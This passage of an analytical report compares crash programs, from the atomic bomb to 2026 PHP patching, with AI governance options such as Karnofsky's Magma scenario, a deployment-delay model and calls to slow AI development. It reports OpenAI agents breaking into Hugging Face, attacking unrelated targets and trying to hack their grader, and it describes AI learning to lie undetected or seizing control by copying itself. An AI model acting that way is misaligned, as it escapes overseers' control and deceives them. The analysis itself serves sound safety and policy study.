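The journalist Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that coordinated disclosure had largely worked, with the help of luck. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. This is hard to judge because a good defense and an exaggerated threat both leave few victims. Servers running old versions of PHP that never received a patch offer a partial test. If attackers have broken into few of them, the difficulty of the exploit probably protected the other servers too. Nobody has published that comparison, and the backdoors on the 22 firewalls are a reason to keep counting break-ins for more than a few weeks.

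*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete. The team had lost only a day or two to the leak, so the difficulty of the problem is a likelier cause than the final rush. Another flaw had become public two days after the October release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). This time the developers decided against an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*), and users waited almost four weeks for a fix. Making users worldwide rush to update again within days might have done more harm than the flaw, though only the developers knew enough to judge.

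### Weaknesses in encryption

Repairing encryption is slower than repairing a program. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to prove that the bank is genuine. This relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes an instant, for example, but recovering them from the product could take longer than the age of the universe. If someone finds a fast way to solve the hard direction, correcting a line of code won't help, so both computers have to switch to a different method.

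The US standards agency had already published the replacements in August 2024. These three post-quantum standards are based on problems that even a future quantum computer should not be able to solve quickly. The government had set a target of completing most of its own switch by 2035.

Switching to new encryption late leaves old messages exposed, because an eavesdropper can record them now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the problem with three quantities. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch, and *z* the years until someone can break the old method. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, attackers will be able to read some of the data while it still needs to be secret. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to switch is safe only if the old method lasts at least 25 years.

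AI has made *z* harder to guess. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had taken only weeks to find two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated method that some old systems still use.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies still brought forward their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

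A few days earlier, on 2 December, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported. The agency saw no immediate threat. According to the *Financial Times*, the findings do not break RSA-2048, the longer-key version common in online finance.

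Withholding the methods is easy to defend. A PHP patch could protect a server within minutes, but a bank or hospital may need years to replace its encryption, so publishing a method would help attackers long before it helped most victims. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend. It denies attackers a hint about where to look, but it also prevents a hospital with limited staff from deciding which systems to replace first. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a third developer may soon find them too and decide differently about whom to tell.

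The British confirmation is the closest thing so far to an independent check. It is more credible because the agency had no product to sell, but the agency learned of the weaknesses from the US government and has published nothing that other cryptographers could examine.

### When the agents belong to the developer

A list of approved customers can't prevent every accident, because a developer also runs its own models, both before and after it sells them. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The safeguards that matter in such a case are the developer's own limits on what an agent can reach, and its own people who watch the agent and can shut it down. One break-in isn't enough to estimate an accident rate without knowing how many hours such agents had run and how often they had nearly caused an accident.

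Responsibility for these safeguards is spread across many groups. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their strongest models, volunteers and a small foundation decide when to release a PHP patch, and each website's owner decides whether to install it. The US government can order repairs only on its own systems, as it did when it gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch PHP. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, AI companies promised outside auditors, who are due by the end of December and have not yet had a chance to find anything.

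So it is hard to know whether defenders or attackers are ahead. For each large search, the public would need to know how many flaws the maintainers confirmed and repaired, and how long operators took to install the repairs. The figures from April's announcement cover only the discoveries. Even less is known about the attackers. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported on 4 December that American officials believed intruders had used an AI-powered framework called ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. The money should go to maintainers if the intruders got in through flaws that defenders had found but not yet repaired, but defenders also need better searches if nobody else knew about the flaws.

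## Which safeguards survived and which were cut

The table compares the race to repair software, the most recent of the eight cases, with the other seven. Some rows combine two programs, and many of the accident figures are estimates.

| Case | Feared event | Safeguards kept | Safeguards cut or missing | Worst accident | Who could stop the work | Was the emergency real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
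| US atomic bomb, 1942–1946 | A German bomb | Construction safety, electrical interlocks, spare reactor channels | Outside inspection, warnings to neighbors, patients' consent | Slotin's accident: 1 death among 8 people exposed (toll of Trinity fallout unknown) | Officers who also answered for the schedule | The war was, but Germany had no production program |
| Soviet and British plutonium, 1946–1957 | Facing a nuclear-armed rival without a bomb | Film badges at Mayak; chimney filters and a milk ban at Windscale | Dose limits and waste storage at Mayak; cooling margins at Windscale | Mayak tank explosion: perhaps 300–600 cancer deaths among 270,000 people | Plant managers and their governments | The rivalry was, but no attack came |
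| Long-range missiles, 1954–1965 | An enemy lead in missiles | Backup designs, factory inspection | Early hazard analysis; clearing people away from fueled missiles | R-16 explosion: about 92 deaths among some 250 people nearby | Test managers and commanders | Soviet missiles existed, but the "missile gap" did not |
| Apollo and Soyuz, 1961–1970 | A rival's lasting lead in space | Engine tests and uncrewed flights (Apollo) | Safety review of the pad test (Apollo); a successful test flight (Soyuz 1) | Apollo fire: all 3 crew members | Managers, safety staff, astronauts | The race was, but politicians chose the dates |
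| Polio vaccine, 1955, and swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Summer polio; a repeat of the 1918 pandemic | A large polio trial; monitoring after release | Government tests of every lot (1955); a point for reconsidering (1976) | Cutter vaccine: 158 paralytic cases and 11 deaths from 405,000 injections | Senior health officials | Polio yes, swine flu no |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020–2021 | More deaths in a pandemic already under way | Full-size trials, independent boards, two months of follow-up | Long-term placebo groups; the right to sue manufacturers | Clotting after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine: 9 deaths, about 1 per 2 million doses | The FDA and the companies | Yes |
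| US missile defense since 2002 | A North Korean missile attack | Flight tests, many of them after deployment | Successful tests before deployment; detailed requirements | No known injuries; 9 misses in 21 attempts | The president, the defense secretary and Congress | Not yet in 2004, but later |
| Software repair, 2024–2026 | Attackers with AI finding flaws first | Human review of PHP patches; private warnings to large hosts | Staged release of CrowdStrike's urgent updates | CrowdStrike update: 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, under 1 percent of the total | Each developer and each website's owner | Yes, though its size is unclear |

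Four patterns seem to run through these rows, but each of them has exceptions.

### Accidents that would cost time

People in a hurry have a selfish reason to keep a safeguard if an accident would slow them down. The bomb project's construction sites fit this idea, because an injured carpenter left a job unfinished. The Covid-19 vaccine makers fit it too, because selling a harmful vaccine could have lost them the public's trust. PHP's developers had a person work on every patch, and a bad patch would have meant another emergency release. The missile defense agency lacked this reason, since a faulty interceptor sitting in a silo delayed nothing, and it installed interceptors of a type that had never hit a target.

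In the other four rows, managers cut safeguards even though an accident could ruin their schedule. The Apollo fire stopped crewed flights for 20 months, and Cutter's vaccine halted the whole polio campaign. The Windscale fire wrecked a reactor that was making material for the hydrogen bomb, and the R-16 explosion killed many of the people who knew how to launch the missile. CrowdStrike also skipped a safeguard that would have saved it days of repairs.

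Even a manager who cares only about the schedule can wrongly skip a safety check. Suppose the check takes one week, and skipping it creates a one-in-50 chance of an accident that stops work for 87 weeks, about as long as the Apollo pause. Skipping it saves one week and adds an average delay of 1.7 weeks. Yet 49 of every 50 managers who skip it will finish a week early and think they judged well.

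Managers tended to guard against accidents they had already seen. After several Saturn engines destroyed themselves, NASA tested later ones thoroughly, but it guarded less against cabin fires, which none of its crews had ever had. Managers who are concerned about the schedule therefore protect people fairly well from common accidents but poorly from rare ones.

### Outsiders and delayed harm

Safeguards were usually weakest for people outside the program and for injuries that would appear late. The ranchers near Trinity and the villagers along the Techa are the clearest examples. Most of the people paralyzed by Cutter's vaccine were relatives or neighbors of vaccinated children and had not agreed to any risk. Airline passengers had no say in how CrowdStrike released its updates. If a president trusts a missile defense too much, the people of a city will suffer the consequences.

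The rocket programs are exceptions. Their own astronauts, engineers and commanders died, because a fueled rocket mainly endangers the people closest to it. Mayak also protected its workers badly. At Windscale, the filters and the milk ban protected the neighbors better than most outsiders were protected in these cases.

Covid-19 vaccines are the most important exception, because nearly all the safeguards in that row protected strangers. A vaccine is useless if strangers refuse to take it, and the FDA could refuse it on their behalf. The ranchers could not refuse the fallout, and nobody with any power spoke for them. The vaccine program's safeguards against delayed harm were still weak, because the companies soon gave up their placebo groups.

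### Risking money and omitting tests

Programs did less damage by spending money before they knew it would pay off than by omitting tests, and this pattern has the best support of the four. The polio foundation ordered vaccine in advance in 1954, NASA risked entire Saturn V rockets on flights without a crew, and Schriever funded a backup missile. The bomb project and the Covid-19 program both paid for rival methods, and Anthropic paid for others to search for software flaws. None of this spending is known to have injured anyone, but vaccine lots released without government tests in 1955 did. Soviet managers put Komarov in a spacecraft that had failed all three of its uncrewed tests. A silo elevator that nobody had analyzed for lowering a fueled missile destroyed a silo, and a CrowdStrike update that skipped the company's usual stages stopped flights and operations.

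The plutonium and missile defense rows are harder to judge. Mayak and Windscale had little money to spare, so they mostly show what can happen when a program can't solve a shortage by spending more. In missile defense neither choice injured anyone, though buying untested interceptors was expensive. Spending at risk can also waste scarce supplies, as it did with vaccine at the Baltimore plant.

NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers offer a comparison from outside the eight cases. The positions of the planets fixed their launch date, and NASA had only 33 months to develop them. According to Bitten (2008), *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends*, analysts at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research company, judged this too short for such a complex spacecraft. Their chart of earlier missions placed the rovers among the failures (Aviation Week, quoted by The Space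 Review). NASA responded by letting the cost grow from $299 million to $420 million, running two or three shifts a day, and building extra hardware for testing. Both rovers landed safely in January 2004 and far outlasted their planned 90 days. NASA spent some of the extra money on more testing, which few of the eight programs did, though two successes can't prove that money makes up for a short schedule.

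### Outside review after a disaster

Outside review grew after disasters in the Apollo and polio vaccine programs. Congress created a safety advisory panel after the Apollo fire, and the government set up a larger vaccine regulator after the Cutter cases. The bomb and missile programs fit this pattern only partly. Los Alamos wrote much stricter rules after Slotin's death, and the Air Force began requiring formal safety programs after a series of failures, but most of the people checking safety still worked for the program.

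Secrecy explains some of the exceptions. The Soviet government hid the Mayak explosion for three decades, so no outsider could demand a review. The British public knew about the Windscale fire, but the government staffed the inquiry with the Atomic Energy Authority's own employees and consultants, then withheld the full report. A disaster seems to lead to outside review mainly when the public learns about it and can see who failed.

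In missile defense, the government weakened independent testing in 2002 and again in 2025, without any disaster to prompt a change in either direction. Covid-19 vaccines had independent boards and a regulator before the first volunteer was injected, partly because of the Cutter polio vaccine incident in 1955. PHP's outside audit in 2024 also came before its emergency. Programs can therefore have outside review from the start, but this is much easier if an earlier generation has already built the institution to do it.

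A race can also give people a reason to develop better safety methods. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces formal limits on acceptable risk to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of accepted everyday risks. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now use a supposed arms race as a reason to discard such limits. However, their history describes standards for civilian power, and the weapons plants of the early Cold War operated before anyone had agreed on a limit.

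### Emergencies that leaders imagined

In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He and his colleagues believed the Soviet Union might soon have enough missiles to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Ellsberg was so worried that he did not bother to join RAND's generous retirement plan. He later concluded that the fear of a missile gap had been "exactly as unfounded in reality" as the earlier fear of a German atomic bomb.

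In June 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb program. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country was short of labor and raw materials. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 but chose not to build many of the early ones. If neither rival was rushing to build these weapons, the American bomb and missile programs could not have prevented the defeat their supporters feared. They mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and five years for large missile forces. The earlier start may also have worsened the arms race, because the bomb arrived while Stalin was still alive and international control was especially hard to negotiate.

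The figures of a decade and five years are guesses. Physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939, and some government would probably have built a bomb during the Cold War. The missile argument also applies better to the buildup after 1957 than to the 1954 decision to develop a missile. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM 15 months before the first successful American test, so the Air Force did have a competitor, although it was wrong about how many missiles the Soviets were making.

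Leaders could have learned more about the threat as the programs went on. In 1941, German scientists had already discovered fission, and nobody in Washington could tell what they were doing with it. By November 1944, American investigators in newly captured Strasbourg had found physicists' papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard similar news from a British colleague that fall and was the only scientist to leave for that reason. The others had many reasons to stay, including the war with Japan, but the danger of a German bomb, which had brought many of them there, was gone.

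The evidence on missiles was less clear. The Air Force and the CIA expected hundreds of Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, while the Army and Navy disagreed and were sidelined. The Soviet leader Khrushchev encouraged the higher estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1961, according to Ellsberg, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about 40 American ICBMs. This meant the supposed missile gap did not exist, but the government classified the estimate above top secret, which kept many of the people arguing about the gap from finding out.

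Defenders of both programs reply that preparing was reasonable even if the threat turned out to be imaginary, just as insuring a house is reasonable even if it never burns down. Before 1942, even a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb was a good reason to start work. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build its first bomb, but it took four years after the war.

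The comparison with insurance is only partly right because, unlike insurance, a bomb or missile program creates dangers of its own and can frighten a rival into starting one. In the 1970s the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program, partly because it assumed that the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969.

The reply is therefore convincing about starting the bomb project in 1941 and missile development in 1954, but much weaker about continuing at full speed in 1945 and 1961. By then, officials had new evidence but no agreed point at which to act on it. The swine flu program had the same problem on a smaller scale.

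### Measuring the effect of schedule pressure

Eight histories are not enough to separate the effects of haste from everything else that went wrong. Researchers have tried to isolate those effects by comparing many hurried decisions with unhurried ones, most thoroughly for medicines.

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs. After the FDA pointed out errors, Carpenter published corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15 percent later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

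That looks like a threefold risk, but it comes from about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes in the records would matter. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings and replied that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself. *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli on a 2012 follow-up study, found further data errors and argued that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. The deadline effect may be real, but these studies alone don't establish it.

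Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this dispute by studying a deadline that no law imposes. They collected 3,312 American approvals and 4,871 from other countries. December had 15 percent of the American approvals, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected from an even spread. In the United States and Europe, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The excess was larger in years with an unusually busy December. They found no sign that December drugs were more novel, or that companies timed their applications to reach tired reviewers.

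The European result is statistically stronger than the American one, which is barely significant. Cohen and colleagues also estimate roughly 1,400 deaths a year. About 77 December drugs a year, with some 1,200 reports each, would produce around 18,500 extra reports if the rate is 20 percent too high, and about 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death. This estimate treats every such report as a death the drug caused, though a report records only a suspicion. It also leaves out patients whom a faster approval helped, as the researchers acknowledge.

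Drugs approved through accelerated programs are 3.5 times as likely to get a black box warning later, according to research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. But these programs are for serious diseases and accept more limited evidence, so speed of review is only one possible cause.

A spacecraft bound for Mars must launch within a few weeks or wait about two years, whereas an Earth-orbiting satellite can usually launch late. In the data Bitten presents, 10 planetary missions overran their planned development time by 4 percent on average, and 56 Earth-orbiting missions by 38 percent. Thirty percent of the planetary missions fully succeeded, compared with 84 percent of the Earth-orbiting ones.

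The gap is large, but reaching another planet is also harder than reaching orbit. On the Aerospace Corporation's complexity scale, NASA's planetary missions averaged 82 percent and its Earth-orbiting missions 60 percent. *The effect of schedule constraints on the success of planetary missions* (2003), the source of the comparison, describes fixed launch dates only as one apparent contributor to the failures. *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment* (Smart, Fryer and Born, 2001) reported that an earlier Aerospace study differed from experience at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

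Research on software has found a pattern similar to that in the drug research. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of 102 papers, reports that most of the high-quality studies found higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. The pressure usually arose because someone had underestimated the cost of the work. Earlier studies summarized in *The impact of emotional contagion on workplace safety* found that workers in heavy industry are more likely to bypass safety rules when under pressure to produce more.

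In a crash program outside the eight cases, American shipyards built Liberty cargo ships faster and faster during the Second World War. Economists long used the yards as a textbook example of learning by practice. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) added records of investment and ship quality from the National Archives and found that the yards had achieved part of the apparent gain in productivity by building worse ships.

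The best evidence that pressure itself causes the damage comes from an experiment by Hill and Stein. They asked scientists in several fields how they would handle a project, and randomly varied how much competition the scientists believed they faced. Those who expected strong competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out harder projects as the explanation. But the scientists were only answering a survey, and they may behave differently in a laboratory.

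Based on these studies, haste probably increases errors, by amounts that range from modest to severe. We can't use them to determine how much faster a crash program should go, because none includes a count of the people who would have been harmed by waiting.

### What eight chosen cases cannot show

The eight cases in the table can't show how often crash programs in general end in disaster, because most of them are famous, and programs often become famous by going very badly or very well. Suppose governments ran 100 crash programs and ten ended in disaster. If historians wrote about all ten disasters but only ten of the other 90 programs, half the programs in their books would be disasters, although the true rate is 10 percent.

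A few striking failures can also distort how people inside an organization judge its programs. From 1992 to 1999 NASA built smaller, cheaper robotic spacecraft under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and many early missions met their goals at much lower cost. After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, people came to regard the whole approach as a failed experiment. *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* (Dillon and Madsen, 2015) examines whether that was an overreaction.

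The table also has no comparison group of programs that ran at normal speed, and those have disasters too. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five failures between 1996 and 1999, none of them in a program racing to meet an emergency. In one, a single wrong number in a software file left a military satellite in a useless orbit. The office in charge of the rocket had halved its support for monitoring software development since 1994 because it considered the software mature. Some of the other missions were under budget and schedule pressure, so conditions weren't perfectly calm. But the failures show that even without an emergency, managers can cut safety work to save money or because nothing has gone wrong lately.

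Ordinary drug approvals have a similar record. Among 548 new drugs approved in the United States, 16 later left the market, according to an earlier study cited in *How safe are new drugs*. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of the new treatments approved between 2001 and 2010 needed significant safety action afterward. Haste therefore may not explain all the problems found after rushed vaccines were released.

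Safety standards also rose over the eight decades that the table covers. The Covid-19 program had a much better safety record than the 1955 polio campaign, but it also had better laboratories and 65 more years of regulation. Comparing programs from the same years avoids this problem, but the countries behind them can still differ in wealth and politics, as they did for Apollo and Soyuz and for the plants at Windscale and Mayak.

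The cases also may not apply to a new technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports the common objection that the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that past cases can still be useful as warnings, since we learn something by discovering why an old policy would not work. That seems right for the four patterns, which describe how people behave under pressure, but less so for the accident figures, which depend on what the technology can do.

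Secrecy may be the hardest of these problems to correct. Someone choosing eight cases in 1975 would have had no reliable account of the Mayak tank explosion and no full report on Windscale, and might have concluded that plutonium plants were fairly safe. The missing accidents are probably worse than average, because governments have the most reason to hide the worst ones.

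## Racing to build defensive AI against dangerous AI

The people who repaired PHP and other software in 2026 used AI to find flaws that a programmer could check one at a time. A broader defense would have to detect and block dangerous AI wherever it appeared, and probably only a very powerful AI could do that. An AI that powerful may itself be dangerous if its developer builds it in a hurry.

### A choice between two risks

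In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) works through this problem for an imaginary company called Magma. Magma expects that within a year it could build AI capable of taking over most scientific and technical work. It probably has between six months and two years before anyone else deploys something similar. Karnofsky cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, whose position now resembles Magma's.

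Magma trains its AI by having people reward behavior they approve of, but they can only judge what they see. If they punish every lie they catch, the AI may become honest or may learn to lie only when nobody can catch it, and both results would look the same during training.

If Magma deploys this AI, the AI might seize control from people, which Karnofsky calls action risk. Internet access might be enough, because the AI could break into other computers, run copies of itself there and persuade people to help it. If Magma holds back, a less careful company may deploy something at least as dangerous, which he calls inaction risk.

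Magma's best hope is an AI safe enough to use against the threat from others. Such an AI could patch software before a hostile AI exploits it, and watch for signs that one is active. It could speed up research on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its developers intend. Magma could then share the results with its rivals. The AI could also help governments check on each other's AI projects. Karnofsky also includes helping a government enforce AI rules with military technology, though he says this raises many other concerns.

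The plan works only if the safe AI systems, together with the people using them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones that others might deploy. Since others keep improving theirs, Magma has to keep building stronger AI and take on action risk each time. Magma also has to be right that it is more careful than its rivals, which any developer can believe about itself. Even structural biologists, with far less at stake, overestimated the threat from their rivals.

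### How long to wait

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how the two risks trade off. The model is not Karnofsky's.

Suppose that if Magma deployed its defensive AI today, the AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Call this r₀. Each month of safety work removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk, so after t months the risk is r = r₀e^(−kt), with k = 0.2. Meanwhile, somebody else's dangerous AI may strike at a monthly rate h, and the chance that it hasn't done so by month t is e^(−ht). If the defensive AI works, it ends that threat for good. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then

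(1 − r) × e^(−ht)

Waiting lowers the risk from Magma's own AI at the rate kr. It also raises the chance that an outside attack comes before a defense that would have worked, at the rate h(1 − r). The best moment to deploy is when these two rates are equal, at r = h/(k + h). With h = 0.01, or roughly a 1 percent chance of an attack each month, Magma should wait about 7.2 months, until the risk from its own AI has fallen to 4.8 percent. With h = 0.03 it should wait 2.1 months, and with h = 0.05 it should not wait at all.

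Magma doesn't know h, so it may choose the wrong delay. The table gives its chance of avoiding both disasters.

| True monthly threat (h) | Deploy at once | Wait 2.1 months | Wait 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 82% | 77% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 78% | 67% |

If Magma thinks h is 0.01 and it is really 0.05, waiting 7.2 months adds 13 percentage points of risk compared with deploying at once. The opposite mistake adds about 9 points. If there is no outside threat, as with the missile gap, deploying at once takes a 20 percent risk for no benefit, so the difference between the two mistakes is not enough reason to hurry. Waiting about two months is a fair compromise, since it adds less than 4 points over the best choice for any h between 0.01 and 0.05.

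Each assumption in the model is open to question. The most generous is that a working defense ends the threat. If it only halves the threat, deploying early gains half as much, and Magma should wait as long as it would if h were half as large. The best delay then rises from 2.1 to 5.3 months at h = 0.03, and from zero to 2.9 months at h = 0.05.

The model also assumes that safety work makes steady progress, which requires researchers to know how to use the extra time. If that work removed only 2 percent of the remaining risk each month, Magma would gain nothing by waiting, even at h = 0.01.

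The outside threat may also grow over time. Suppose nobody else can build a dangerous AI for six months, after which h jumps to 0.05. Magma could then do six months of safety work at no risk and deploy with a 94 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent if it deployed today.

The real world also has more than one AI developer. If three companies each deploy a defensive AI with a 13 percent chance of disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three are safe is only 66 percent. The model treats a disaster from the outside threat and one from a failed defense as equally bad. If the outside threat is a costly cyberattack but a failed defense could mean losing control of AI permanently, Magma should wait longer before deploying. It should wait less if many people would die without medicines that the AI could help discover.

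In this model, halving the outside threat helps exactly as much as doubling the speed of safety work. At h = 0.03, either change raises the best chance of success from 82 to 86 percent. Magma can hire more safety researchers by itself, but it usually needs other companies or governments to reduce the outside threat.

### Defense first, or a slower pace

The case for putting defense first is that too many companies and countries can build powerful AI for anyone to stop them all, but a careful developer with a lead can use that lead to protect others. Anthropic tried to do this by giving software companies early access to Mythos. The argument is strongest where defenders can remove a threat completely, such as by repairing a known software flaw. It is weaker for biological weapons, which may be much easier to make than to defend against.

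In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued for a slower pace instead. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed. A few days before Amodei's call, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

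Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and might soon advance faster than people could understand and control it. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

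His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

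Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time. He thinks they can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the delay model, he is claiming that k has gone up, which makes waiting more worthwhile.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI may improve itself without people. He still rejected a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work will make AI turn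 out well. This gap is serious because the choice between slowing down and stopping depends on that claim.

Critics also suspected Amodei's motives. According to Berkowitz, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic by stopping open-source AI. Musk also had a financial reason for supporting it, because Anthropic rents a large amount of computing capacity from him. But a company can gain from a rule that also protects the public, so the rule still needs to be judged on its merits.

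There is more reason to doubt that the companies will follow through. In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, which shows that a company can hold itself back. But in November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released a new version of Astra. These releases make it hard for an outsider to tell whether the companies are pacing frontier development or proceeding as usual. They don't break any promise, because Amodei had said pacing would not mean halting progress.

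Competition may not be the only reason AI companies are moving fast. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view that everyone in AI wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, an agreement among companies would relieve the pressure on leaders who want to be careful but would do little to restrain those who want to go fast. That would take a law or some other form of force.

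### Deterrence, a central project and a halt

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to restrain each other through threats of sabotage. If one country seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals can sabotage the project, with anything from a cyberattack to a strike on a data center. This threat should deter countries from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. To keep the deterrence stable, it suggests that governments state in advance what would provoke them, make data centers easier to observe and build them far from cities.

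Deterrence doesn't require rivals to trust each other, and it could slow down a reckless government that ignores every treaty. But it also makes defensive AI risky to build. Hendrycks and colleagues list "superweapons" that might provoke a rival, including a missile defense good enough to stop an enemy from striking back. A country building powerful AI purely for protection could therefore look to other countries as if it were preparing to attack.

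Another difficulty, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), is that each AI project would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing its work but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and sabotage it. That balance might hold while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but it could fail if AI needs fewer.

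A government could also bring AI development into a single national project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether it is wise. Under her proposals, the project would legally need approval from a board of technical experts before training a new model. Engineers as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint, and staff who disagreed could have someone else argue their case anonymously.

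These safeguards address many of the failures of the atomic bomb project, where safety engineers could only advise. A single project would also end the race between American companies. But it could intensify the race with China, and a president who wanted a quick result might persuade Congress to weaken the board.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favor halting dangerous AI work. They want governments first to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring of computer chips that would let the world stop such work on demand. The halt would then last until researchers had good reason to think that progress was safe, which might take decades. The table gives their ratings of four possible paths.

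| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the halt scores so well partly because they assume it works. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. Amodei objects that authoritarian governments might keep developing AI while others stop. Still, even someone who opposes a halt today has reason to want the off switch, because without it nobody could order a worldwide stop if a serious danger appeared.

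### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI before China. Some critics call such a race a "Manhattan trap", arguing that the best reason for racing is also a reason to avoid it.

According to this argument, a race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is more dangerous the more decisive winning would be. A country would race because it believed that the first to build superintelligence could dominate the world. If its rival believed the same, the rival would have a strong motive to attack before the leader finished. And an AI strong enough to overpower a nuclear-armed country might also be strong enough to overpower the people who built it.

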